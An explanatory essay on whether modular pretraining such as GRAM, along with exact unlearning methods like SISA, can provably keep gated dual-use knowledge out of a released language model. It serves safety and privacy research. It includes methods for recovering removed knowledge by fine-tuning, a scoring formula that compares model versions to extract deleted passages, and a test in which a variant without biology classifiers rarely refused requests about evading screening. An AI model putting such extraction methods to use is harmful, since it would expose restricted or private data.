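# Can modular pretraining provably keep gated knowledge out of a language model?

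## Removable modules and four meanings of "absent"

Modular pretraining is a family of methods for training a language model so that what it learns from sensitive text, such as virology papers, collects in separate parts of the network. The developer can delete those parts before releasing the model publicly, or leave them switched on for a vetted laboratory. Researchers have so far tried the approach on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied the version it helped to develop to any production model and may never do so. Whether anyone can prove that the deleted knowledge is absent depends on what "absent" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

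### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the parameters get their values. The developer starts with random parameters, runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The developer then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and uses it to adjust the parameters slightly so that the loss on that batch falls. This adjustment is called a gradient step. Each step starts from the parameters the last one produced, so a single batch can affect everything that comes after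 it.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately through a row of simple units called neurons. Adding extra neurons to an MLP layer adds a term to its output, and taking them out removes only that term, so the MLP layer is a convenient place for a removable module.

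Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less text. Companies use it to shape how a model responds to users, but someone with a copy of the parameters can also use it to teach the model things the company left out.

### Why developers want removable knowledge

Much of the knowledge in a language model is dual-use. For example, virology that helps one person develop a vaccine may help another make a pathogen more dangerous. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the wording of a request is often not enough to tell which of them is asking. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus could come from a student, or from someone who has split a harmful project into ordinary technical questions. This concern has some basis in practice. According to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?*,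 a September 2026 Anthropic report described five cases in which scientists used the company's chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons.

Wybitul proposes checking who the user is and granting access accordingly, and companies have started to do something like this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

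For everyone else, companies mostly rely on training the model to refuse and on classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Both leave the knowledge in the weights, so someone who gets past them can draw on all of it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this, because the testers had several variants with the same underlying checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) and different safeguards, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. They found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks. On a test about evading screening, an early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which always refused.

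The obvious alternative is data filtering, in which the developer removes the restricted text from the corpus before pretraining so that the model is never taught it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Training two models may well be affordable, but the cost rises quickly with more groups, because each group that needs a different mix of knowledge needs its own model, and four restricted domains allow sixteen mixes.

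Modular pretraining aims to get all sixteen from one training run. The developer labels the training text by domain and adds a small module for each restricted domain. On virology text, the training procedure directs the gradient step to the virology module and wholly or partly shields the core, the parameters that every configuration of the model shares. After training, the developer deletes the virology module for users who should not have it. The model those users receive is called the served core. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar earlier method, with biology as the removable subject in a model trained on Wikipedia.

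A larger test came in July 2026 with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from the firm AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) first trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics in modules. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Finally, they trained a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They claim that a model with a module deleted "approximates" one trained on filtered data.

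That is a claim about experimental results. The paper has no theorem that limits how far the served core can differ from a filtered model, and in the main experiments the core took some gradient steps on gated text, meaning text labelled as belonging to a restricted domain. The paper also acknowledges other limits. It measures next-token prediction, not performance on practical tasks, and it leaves open how later training such as instruction tuning would affect the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with useful knowledge that no method could separate them.

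### The compute ratio

GRAM's results come mostly as compute ratios. Loss is an awkward measure to compare because it falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so that a small difference in loss late in a run can represent a great deal of training. Roland and colleagues convert loss into training time. They train a baseline model on all the data, gated text included, and record its loss on each domain about a hundred times along the way. To those points they fit a curve,

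L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants particular to the domain. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of a model M on the domain is then

CR(M) = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose that A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, reaching a final loss of 3.16. If a served core has a loss of 3.39 on virology text, its compute ratio is 0.5, because the baseline reached that loss at about step 50,000. A loss only 7 per cent higher than the baseline's therefore halves the ratio.

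The paper's ideal ratio for a removed domain is 0, but even filtered models come nowhere near it, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the virology is gone. In the experiment with children's stories, filtered models that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because most of what helps to predict such a story is ordinary English. GRAM scored 0.61 with the module for that topic deleted, and the paper's point is that this is close to the filtered models' score.

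The baseline also improves as models grow. The ratio on removed domains fell with model size, but Roland and colleagues note in a blog post under the paper's title that the bigger models were still better at the removed material in absolute terms. The ratio also averages over a lot of text, so a single memorised sentence would presumably make no visible difference to it. Even within a few sample sentences, deleting a module raised the loss on specialist terms such as "fission" and hardly changed it on other tokens.

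### The filtered model as the reference

Comparisons like these treat a filtered model as the standard for successful removal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) follows the usual design, training one model from scratch on the full corpus and others from scratch on filtered versions, then comparing them. A filtered model is a sound standard for removing the gated text's influence, because text that was never in the corpus cannot have affected the parameters.

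A filtered model is a poor reference, however, if the labels miss much of the restricted text. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) observes that filtering depends on finding nearly every piece of text that gives rise to the capability. Roland and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with half of the labels missing. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text, so half of the restricted text stayed in the corpus. The filtered models' average compute ratio on the restricted domains was then 0.85, against 0.60 for GRAM.

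A filtered model need not be safe, even if the labels used to filter its data were perfect. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove training data's effects from a model, calls retraining from scratch the "gold standard". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) keep the quotation marks in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* because retraining deals only with information directly observable in the deleted data and doesn't guarantee anything about what the model can output. Some practical evidence supports this caution. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering protein models was effective and selective but did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. The filtered model therefore seems a good reference for whether gated text had an effect, but a much weaker one for whether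 a model is safe to release.

### Four meanings, written out

R is the retained text, G is the gated text, and C(R, G) is the served core that remains when the modules are removed after training on both. F(R) is the filtered model, which the same training recipe produces from R alone. C(R, G) and F(R) are random because the starting parameters and batch order are random, so the exact statements are about probabilities. S is any set of possible parameter values.

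No influence means that the served core would have been the same whatever the gated data had contained. For all gated corpora G and G′, the empty one included, and for every S:

Pr[C(R, G) ∈ S] = Pr[C(R, G′) ∈ S]

The idea comes from information security, where non-interference means that restricted inputs cannot change what an unauthorised user observes. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted it to models with a separate expert module for each body of access-controlled text. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, give a version for systems whose outputs involve chance. Both groups compare what the system outputs to a given user. The formula above is stricter because it compares the parameters themselves.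 If the parameters have the same distribution, so does anything a user could compute from them, even with a full copy of the weights. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, make a claim of this type for a switchable image-retrieval model, apart from a list of side channels that they audit.

Bounded influence allows the gated text some effect and puts a ceiling on it. For every S:

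Pr[C(R, G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(R) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with C and F exchanged. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give this as one accepted way to make "almost the same as retraining" precise. The constant ε limits how much likelier any outcome can become, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0.1 no outcome becomes more than about 11 per cent likelier, setting δ aside. At ε = 5 the permitted factor is 148, and it is fair to wonder what such a guarantee is good for. Tiwari and colleagues propose a close relative that compares two gated corpora directly, without going through a filtered model. The two versions are easy to convert when δ = 0: if every core is within ε of the filtered model, any two cores are within 2ε of each other.

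A measured match is the claim that GRAM's experiments support. For every test t on a chosen list, with a tolerance τ:

|t(C) − t(F)| ≤ τ

Here C and F are particular trained models, or averages over a few of them. GRAM's list consists of the loss on each domain and the loss after fine-tuning on a small amount of restricted text, about half a million tokens in the larger experiments.

No usable knowledge means that nobody can get the restricted capability out of the served core within a stated budget. For every attack a that costs no more than B:

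E[P(a(C))] ≤ κ

where P is performance at the restricted task after the attack, E is the average over chance, and κ is the highest performance the developer will accept. The formula follows the pattern of a definition in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). That definition has a further condition: an attack counts as a success only if the model still works normally afterwards. Without it, an attacker could cram a pile of virology text into a ruined model and call that extraction.

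The claim has to include the attacker's budget, because with unlimited money an attacker could train a virology model from scratch and no core would qualify. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in fine-tuning updates. It defines recovery time as the number of updates after which the expected loss on the attacker's data first falls to a threshold. The recovery time for a family of attacks is that of the fastest one. A core then has no usable knowledge if the fastest attack takes more than B updates.

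### Which claims imply which

If G′ is empty, the right-hand side of the no-influence formula becomes the filtered model, and the formula becomes bounded influence with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Conversely, bounded influence with both constants at zero implies no influence if the bound covers every possible gated corpus, since all the cores then share the distribution of one filtered model. Wutschitz and colleagues draw the same connection to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result. Under mild assumptions, they equate non-interference with differential privacy when both constants are zero. When ε is above zero, bounded influence is a weaker claim than no influence.

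Neither claim implies that usable knowledge is absent. The filtered model may have learned it from the retained text, and a core that matches that model perfectly will then have it too. Rosati and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. Complete filtering reduces the dependence between the weights and the excluded data to zero, but the safe text may still support the harmful task. They also construct an artificial model that has no dependence on the excluded data and whose internal representation carries no information about the right answers. It still recovers the task in one gradient step.

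Bounded influence does allow conclusions about the filtered model to carry over to the core. The outcome of an attack depends on the core and on whatever the attacker brings along, so for any attack:

Pr[attack succeeds on C] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attack succeeds on F] + δ

If an attack succeeds against 1 per cent of filtered models, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001 it succeeds against at most 1.75 per cent of served cores. This bound is useful, but the 1 per cent has to come from testing filtered models against real attacks, because no theorem about influence provides it.

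A measured match proves none of the other three. Rosati and colleagues show this with a toy model that has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and serves as the model's prediction. The model trains once on a gated example whose label Y is either +1 or −1, and then on a long run of harmless examples with the label 0. With a step size of 0.1, the gated example moves the parameter to 0.1 · Y, and each harmless example multiplies it by 0.9. After a hundred harmless examples, the parameter is about 0.0000027 · Y. The filtered model's parameter is exactly 0, so the two models would match under any test with a sensible tolerance. But the gated example still had an influence, no bound holds except the trivial one with δ = 1, and anyone with the weights can recover Y from the parameter's sign.

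Something similar happens in real networks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from what its parameters still held.

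A model can also have less usable knowledge than a filtered model without matching one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained on a filtered corpus and interleaved gradient steps that suppressed medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, bringing the model to an unfiltered model's loss took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Such suppression is itself a form of influence by the restricted text, but a developer who cares only about resistance to attack might reasonably prefer it to a proof that the text had no effect.

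"No influence" nearly implies "measured match", allowing for some chance variation. Two runs of the same recipe with different random starts do not score identically, and a reference model with a different architecture may differ for reasons unrelated to the gated text.

### Three cases

Suppose the gated text contains a random six-digit access code that appears nowhere else. If the gated text had no influence, the core is statistically independent of the code, and an attacker with no other source has a one-in-a-million chance per guess, whatever the attack. Because the retained text offers no clue to the code, proving that the gated text had no influence also proves that the core doesn't know the code. Bounded influence with ε = 3 can raise the chance for a first guess to about 20 in a million, plus δ. Even a small δ matters, since a value of 0.001 would add 1,000 in a million. A measured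 match is evidence about the code only if one of the tests happened to probe for it.

A fact can appear in both the gated and the retained text. For example, a virology paper and an encyclopaedia might both give the incubation period of measles. Yoon and colleagues argue that a model retrained without the deleted data should be able to answer from the remaining copy, and so should any correctly treated model. A core that answers can therefore meet the no-influence, bounded-influence and measured-match definitions, but it fails the usable-knowledge definition if the developer counts the fact as restricted. If the core does not answer, the match is in doubt, since a model that has only learned to refuse can get a perfect score for forgetting while behaving quite unlike the filtered model. To keep the fact out of the core, the developer needs to find the encyclopaedia entry and gate that too.

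The remedy fails for a fact that a reader can work out from the retained text. For example, the gated text might give a train's arrival time as 10:15, while one retained page gives its departure time as 9:40 and another gives the journey time as 35 minutes. As with measles, the core may satisfy all three comparisons with the filtered model and still produce the arrival time. But here a search of the retained text for "10:15" finds nothing to gate. The developer would have to withhold the departure time or the journey time, each of which is harmless and useful by itself.

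## Exact unlearning by retraining on shards

Privacy researchers were proving theorems about deleting training data years before GRAM. Cao and Yang named the problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They were considering users who wanted their data removed from a recommendation system, and malware detectors that attackers had misled with false training samples. Retraining without the unwanted data would work, but it took more than a day for one of the detectors.

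The faster method suits models that depend on the training data only through a few totals. A simple spam filter, for example, may store how many spam messages contained each word. To delete a message, the operator subtracts its words from those counts and recomputes the filter, which is identical to a retrained one. On the malware detector, this took less than a second. Neural networks don't allow such subtraction, because every gradient step depends on the ones before it.

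### Equality of distributions

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, supplied a formal definition, after one of them received an email from the medical database UK Biobank about participants who had withdrawn. Let A(D) be the model that a training recipe A produces from a dataset D, and let U(D, x) be the result of training on D and then deleting the record x. Deletion is exact if, for every D, every x and every set S of possible models:

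Pr[U(D, x) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S]

Exact unlearning doesn't guarantee a good model, because its definition has the same training recipe A on both sides. If A produces poor models, exact deletion only has to produce equally poor ones.

The definition extends from one record to many. If x is the whole gated corpus, the right-hand side is the filtered model, and exactness for every possible gated corpus amounts to no influence.

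Comparing two finished models cannot prove that unlearning was exact. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that two runs on the same data can produce different parameters, and runs on different data can produce the same ones. The proof has to come from how the training works. Average test scores are also weak evidence. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, tested leading approximate methods, which adjust a trained model with little compute and offer no such proof. The methods came close to retraining on average but could be far from it on individual records, and larger gaps were associated with more privacy leakage.

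### How SISA works

Bourtoule and colleagues also introduced the best-known exact method, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data at random into shards, so that each record is in exactly one. A separate copy of the model trains on each shard, and the copies never exchange gradients or parameters. The developer also divides each shard into slices. The copy trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. For each query, every copy makes a prediction, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.

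When someone withdraws a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, goes back to the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains that copy without the record. The other copies were never trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. The retrained copy has gone through the same steps as if the record had never existed, so it has the same distribution as a copy trained without the record from the start.

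Suppose N records are split into k equal shards, and training time is proportional to the number of records processed. Without slices, deleting one record means retraining on N/k − 1 records, while an ordinary model would have to be retrained on N − 1. Retraining the shard therefore takes about 1/k as long.

Slicing saves a little more. If a shard has m slices and every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, stage i costs i units, and the whole run costs 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. A deletion from slice j forces the developer to repeat stages j to m. Stage i therefore needs repeating for i of the m possible positions of the record, and the average cost is

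(1² + 2² + … + m²)/m = (m + 1)(2m + 1)/6

Dividing by the cost of the whole run gives 2/3 + 1/(3m). The expected cost of one deletion, as a share of full retraining, is then

(1/k) · (2/3 + 1/(3m))

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this comes to 3.4 per cent, which makes unlearning about 30 times faster than retraining everything. Nearly all the gain comes from the shards, because slicing saves at most a third on average.

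The speed-up shrinks quickly when several deletion requests arrive together. With k shards, q random deletions touch k · (1 − (1 − 1/k)^q) shards on average. For 20 shards, that is 6.7 after 8 deletions, 12.1 after 18 and 17.3 after 39. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a similar pattern with 20 shards and 50 slices. Their speed-up was 4.63× for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, 2.45× for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers, and 1.36× for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The speed-up disappeared beyond about three requests per shard.

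Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the first two datasets. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct category was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. The paper attributes this drop to each copy seeing too few examples of each category. Starting every copy from a model already trained on other data can reduce the loss. With this change, the same measure fell by less than 1 point on a smaller image dataset split into ten shards. But the guarantee then no longer covers the data used to train the starting model.

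### From one record to a whole domain

SISA saves compute only if deletions are few and scattered, and removing a restricted domain meets neither condition. Deleting a single sequence affects one shard, but GRAM's virology corpus of about 40 million tokens would make about 39,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the developer distributes them at random over 20 shards, each shard gets about 1,950. The chance that a particular shard gets none is 0.95 to the power of 39,000, which is less than 1 in 10^868. Removing virology then means retraining all 20 copies. The checkpoints don't help either, because with 50 slices the first slice of each shard already contains about 39 virology sequences.

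If all the virology is in its own shard, the developer can drop the copy of the model trained on that shard and retrain nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a milder form of this. They imagined a company whose users in three countries differ in how likely they are to withdraw their data, and grouped the data most likely to be deleted into a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, and accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent with random shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses variants of SISA to limit the retraining needed to remove a whole category of images, which in an ordinary network meant retraining all of it.

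Modular pretraining is the limiting case, in which the developer knows before training exactly which data will have to be removed and that it will all be removed together. But removing a component is exact unlearning only if nothing else in the system learned from that component's data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight each copy's vote, and noted that a deletion could then require retraining the controller too. They found the improvement too small to justify this. A language model that learns which module to use has the same problem if it learns this partly from gated text.

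Records can also influence a model through the way the data is sorted into shards. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that if a clustering algorithm assigns the shards, removing one group of records can move others to different clusters, and the developer may have to rerun everything. A fixed rule that labels each document independently of the others avoids this.

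### When people react to the model

SISA's proof assumes that people choose what to delete without knowing anything about the randomness in training, such as which record went to which shard. This assumption is often false. For example, someone may withdraw their data because the published model repeated their address. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts a user who can react to the effects of other people's deletions with one who has to accept the model once the company publishes it.

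*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which the guarantee fails badly. Every training example occurs exactly twice, and the developer scatters the data at random over three shards. The model trained on each shard is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples it has seen and a blank for all others. The majority vote is right when the two duplicates are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. An adversary looks at the predictions and deletes every example that the system gets right. In each remaining pair, both duplicates are in the same shard, so the right label gets only one vote out of three and the system is wrong about every remaining example. Retraining from scratch would scatter these examples afresh and get about two-thirds of them right. The distributions that result from unlearning and from retraining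 from scratch are therefore about as different as they could be, even though the developer followed SISA exactly.

They also attacked real image classifiers. A network tends to be overconfident about examples it trained on, so they guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose copy was most confident of the right label. They then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards. Under full retraining with a fresh split, the copies for those shards should do worse than the others half the time. On three standard datasets, SISA's rate differed from that by more than chance would explain.

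Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding how records were randomly assigned to shards. The system publishes only noisy votes, with enough noise to make the outputs differentially private with respect to that assignment. Differential privacy usually protects the records themselves, but here it protects their assignment to shards. Each answer uses up some of a fixed privacy budget, and when it runs out the developer has to retrain everything with a new split. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their theorem are too poor to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, adding modest noise during training stopped their own attack and slightly reduced accuracy, but other attacks might do better.

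Fresh randomness doesn't always remove the influence of a deleted record. Suppose a model reveals that one patient has a rare inherited disease, and the patient's relatives respond by withdrawing their own records. Even if the patient's record is also deleted, a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data still reflects it, because it led to the relatives' records being removed. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) concludes that, when deletion requests can depend on published models, protecting deleted records also requires protecting the privacy of the records that stay.

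Modules mostly avoid the shard-guessing attack because a label decides where each text goes, and the developer normally chooses the domains before training. Gupta and colleagues note that methods without randomness at training time are already safe from adaptive requests. But a core's starting parameters are still random, and the problem can return when a developer chooses among trained cores. If the developer trains eight cores and releases whichever works best with its virology module, the virology text has influenced which core is released, even if it never changed a parameter in any of them.

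### Comparing the model before and after

Exact deletion constrains only the model that exists after the deletion. Ginart and colleagues remark that even a program that publishes its entire dataset can support exact deletion, since it can publish the dataset again without the record. Anyone who kept the first version can then find the deleted record by comparing the two. Cao and Yang describe a real attack of this kind on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, in which researchers used changes in the recommendations to work out what individual users had bought.

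Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, did the same with language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama2-7B and Phi-1.5, on a dataset, and then fine-tuned the original models again without a random tenth of it. Their attacker can see the probabilities that both versions give to each next token, and knows the beginning of a deleted passage. To guess how it continues, the attacker scores each candidate token by

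log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities from the two versions and w is a number above 1. The formula exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose the passage begins "The patient lives in", and both versions give "London" a probability of 0.3, while "Leeds" fell from 0.1 to 0.01. With w = 2, the score is the logarithm of p_before²/p_after, which is 0.3 for London and 1.0 for Leeds. The attacker picks Leeds, although the older version by itself would have said London. A filter excludes tokens that the older version considers very unlikely, since tiny probabilities would otherwise produce nonsense.

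The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

| Data and model | Later version only | Earlier version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Biology papers, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |

These results are consistent with the theorem, because the later version on its own reveals almost nothing about the deleted text. The text leaks from the earlier version, and the later one helps the attacker tell which of the earlier version's predictions came from that text. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted reduced the leak only slightly, and noise heavy enough to cancel the attack's advantage ruined the model. These results all concern fine-tuning data that the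 models were trained on two or three times. Text that appears only once in pretraining is probably harder to extract.

With removable modules, the "before" and "after" versions are both available for as long as the developer serves them. If the core is public, every vetted customer with the module switched on can compare the two. The comparison may even be cleaner than in these experiments, because both versions have the same core, with no retraining between them. Someone with only the core gains nothing from this attack. For dual-use knowledge, the extra leak hardly matters, because a vetted virologist is supposed to have the virology. It does matter if the module's training data includes text that users may draw on but shouldn't read word for word, such as patient records. The attack works with saved token probabilities alone, so developers would have reason to limit access to those even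 for vetted users.

### Exact unlearning in language models

Running SISA on a large language model takes a lot of compute. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) explains that with n shards, the compute needed for a deletion falls in proportion to 1/n, but every query has to go through n models. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), such methods are rarely practical for modern language models because they need storage and special training pipelines. Most successors therefore leave the pretrained model unchanged and apply sharded retraining only to small additions.

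Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters that add a correction to a layer's frozen weights. They train the last layer's adapter on the first slice of data, freeze it, then train the adapter one layer down on the first two slices, and so on. Each adapter depends only on its own slice and earlier ones. If someone withdraws a record from slice 3 of 5, the developer switches off adapters 3, 4 and 5 and keeps using adapters 1 and 2, without retraining. A deletion from slice 1 disables every adapter, so the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders. The authors prove that the developer never needs more orders than slices, and they tested the method on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

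This arrangement is already close to a core with a module. A sensitive domain that comes last in the order can depend on everything before it, and switching it off removes nothing else.

Kuo and colleagues merge the parts into one model instead. They fine-tune a pretrained model separately on each of up to 2,500 small datasets, such as one user's posts, then add the combined parameter changes to the original model. To delete a dataset, the developer repeats its fine-tuning run and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the merged model. The repeated run must use the same random seeds, hardware and software to reproduce the original exactly. The advantage over SISA is having only one model to store and run.

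Plain merging loses a lot of accuracy when there are many parts. Existing remedies compare the parts, for example to decide whether each parameter should go up or down, but this makes every part depend on all the others, so a deletion means redoing all of them. Kuo and colleagues choose a direction for each parameter at random before any training, and allow each part to move it only that way. They also store a mask for each part, which records the parameters it moved, and apply it when the model performs that part's task. They report accuracy 5 to 80 per cent better than with plain merging, and deletions that need up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods. Their models had between 700 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

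Both methods cover only fine-tuning data. Kuo and colleagues say that exact unlearning is impossible for a starting model trained in the ordinary way. This rules out both methods for most dual-use knowledge, because pretraining data from the open web already includes a good deal of virology, so isolation would have to begin in pretraining.

Complete isolation would be impractical. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) observe in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* that exact methods can take more computation than full retraining, and that small shards can produce weak models. The weakness is severe for language, because a virology model trained alone would have to learn both virology and English from 40 million tokens. That is 0.25% of the 16 billion tokens of general text in GRAM's larger experiment.

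The obvious compromise is to let information flow only from the core to the module. The developer trains the core on general text alone, then freezes it and trains the virology module on top. The module can rely on the core for English, and deleting the module is still exact unlearning because training it never changed the core. As with a filtered model, the core misses whatever it could have learned about chemistry or statistics from the virology papers.

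## When a modular design proves that gated data had no influence

When the developer freezes the core before training any module, a short proof shows that the gated text had no influence on the core. The proof follows a method that security researchers developed in the 1980s for computers with many users. Applying it to a real training run takes more care, because with ordinary training code, gated text can affect the core in several ways even when no gradient from that text reaches it.

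### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced non-interference as a definition of security for shared computers. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that moves from state to state as its users submit actions. Take any sequence of actions α, and let purge(α) be what remains after deleting every action by users who work with secrets. For every α and every action a by an ordinary user, a secure system must satisfy

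output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α)), a)

where run(α) is the state that the machine reaches after α. Ordinary users then see exactly what they would have seen if nobody had ever worked with the secrets.

Rushby notes that a system can fully obey its access rules and still be obviously insecure. In a modular model, for example, restricting the virology module to vetted users offers little protection if the core has also learned the virology.

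Tiwari and colleagues replace the users' actions with training data. They divide a dataset D into domains and give each user an access policy a, which lists the domains that the user may draw on. If two datasets D and D′ agree on all of those domains, then for every query x:

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Here M_D(a, x) is the probability distribution over outputs of a model trained on D. The condition covers both what the output contains and when it stops.

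Two training runs on identical data would usually fail this condition unless they also made the same random choices. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore treat training and answering as one random procedure f. For a group of users U, they write D_U for the data that every member of the group may read. Whenever D_U = D′_U, the procedure must satisfy, for every query x and every set of outputs S:

Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

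This formula considers one query at a time, so it can miss information that several answers reveal together. For example, chance during training might fix a model's answers to two questions, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If a secret bit in the gated text decides whether the two answers agree, they reveal the bit together, even though neither reveals it alone. The no-influence formula avoids this problem because it compares the parameters themselves.

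### The proof for a frozen core

While the core trains, each update depends on its current parameters θ, the values o that the optimizer has stored from earlier steps, and the state r of the random number generator that picks the next batch. Together these make up the core's state, c = (θ, o, r). The training program computes each state from the one before it and the retained text R:

c(t+1) = update(c(t), R)

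Suppose two runs have the same random seed and retained text, but different gated text, G and G′. Their core states are equal at step 0 because the starting parameters come from the seed. If the states are equal at step t, both runs draw the same batch from R, compute the same gradient and make the same adjustment, so the states are also equal at step t + 1. By induction, they are equal at every step until the developer freezes the core. After that, training on gated text changes only the modules, so both runs end with bit-for-bit identical cores.

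Because this is true for every seed, the distribution of cores is the same for G and G′ if the developer picks the seed without regard to the gated text. This is the no-influence formula. Graphics processors may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so even identical runs can differ a little. This variation can be treated as extra randomness in the proof, as long as it is independent of the gated text.

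The developer might prefer to alternate general and gated batches instead of training in two phases. Rushby's version of the "unwinding theorem", due originally to Goguen and Meseguer, covers this case. It reduces non-interference to conditions on single steps, and its proof is also an induction, over the sequence of actions. For a modular model the conditions are:

- A step on gated text leaves the core's state unchanged.
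- A step on general text computes the core's new state from its old state and the general text alone.
- The served core's answers depend only on the core's state.

These conditions allow a module to use the core's output freely. But if a module is switched on during a training step on general text, its output affects the core's gradient, and the second condition fails.

### How gated text can still reach the core

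The optimizer can easily let gated data influence the core. AdamW, a common choice, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in every step, so a gated batch that enters the core's averages goes on affecting the core during later general batches. Setting the core's gradient to zero on gated batches doesn't fully solve this, because AdamW would still move the core according to its old averages and shrink its parameters slightly. The core would then depend on how many gated batches there were and when they came. Roland and colleagues use a separate optimizer for each set of parameters, which prevents this influence if the program skips the core's optimizer entirely on gated batches.

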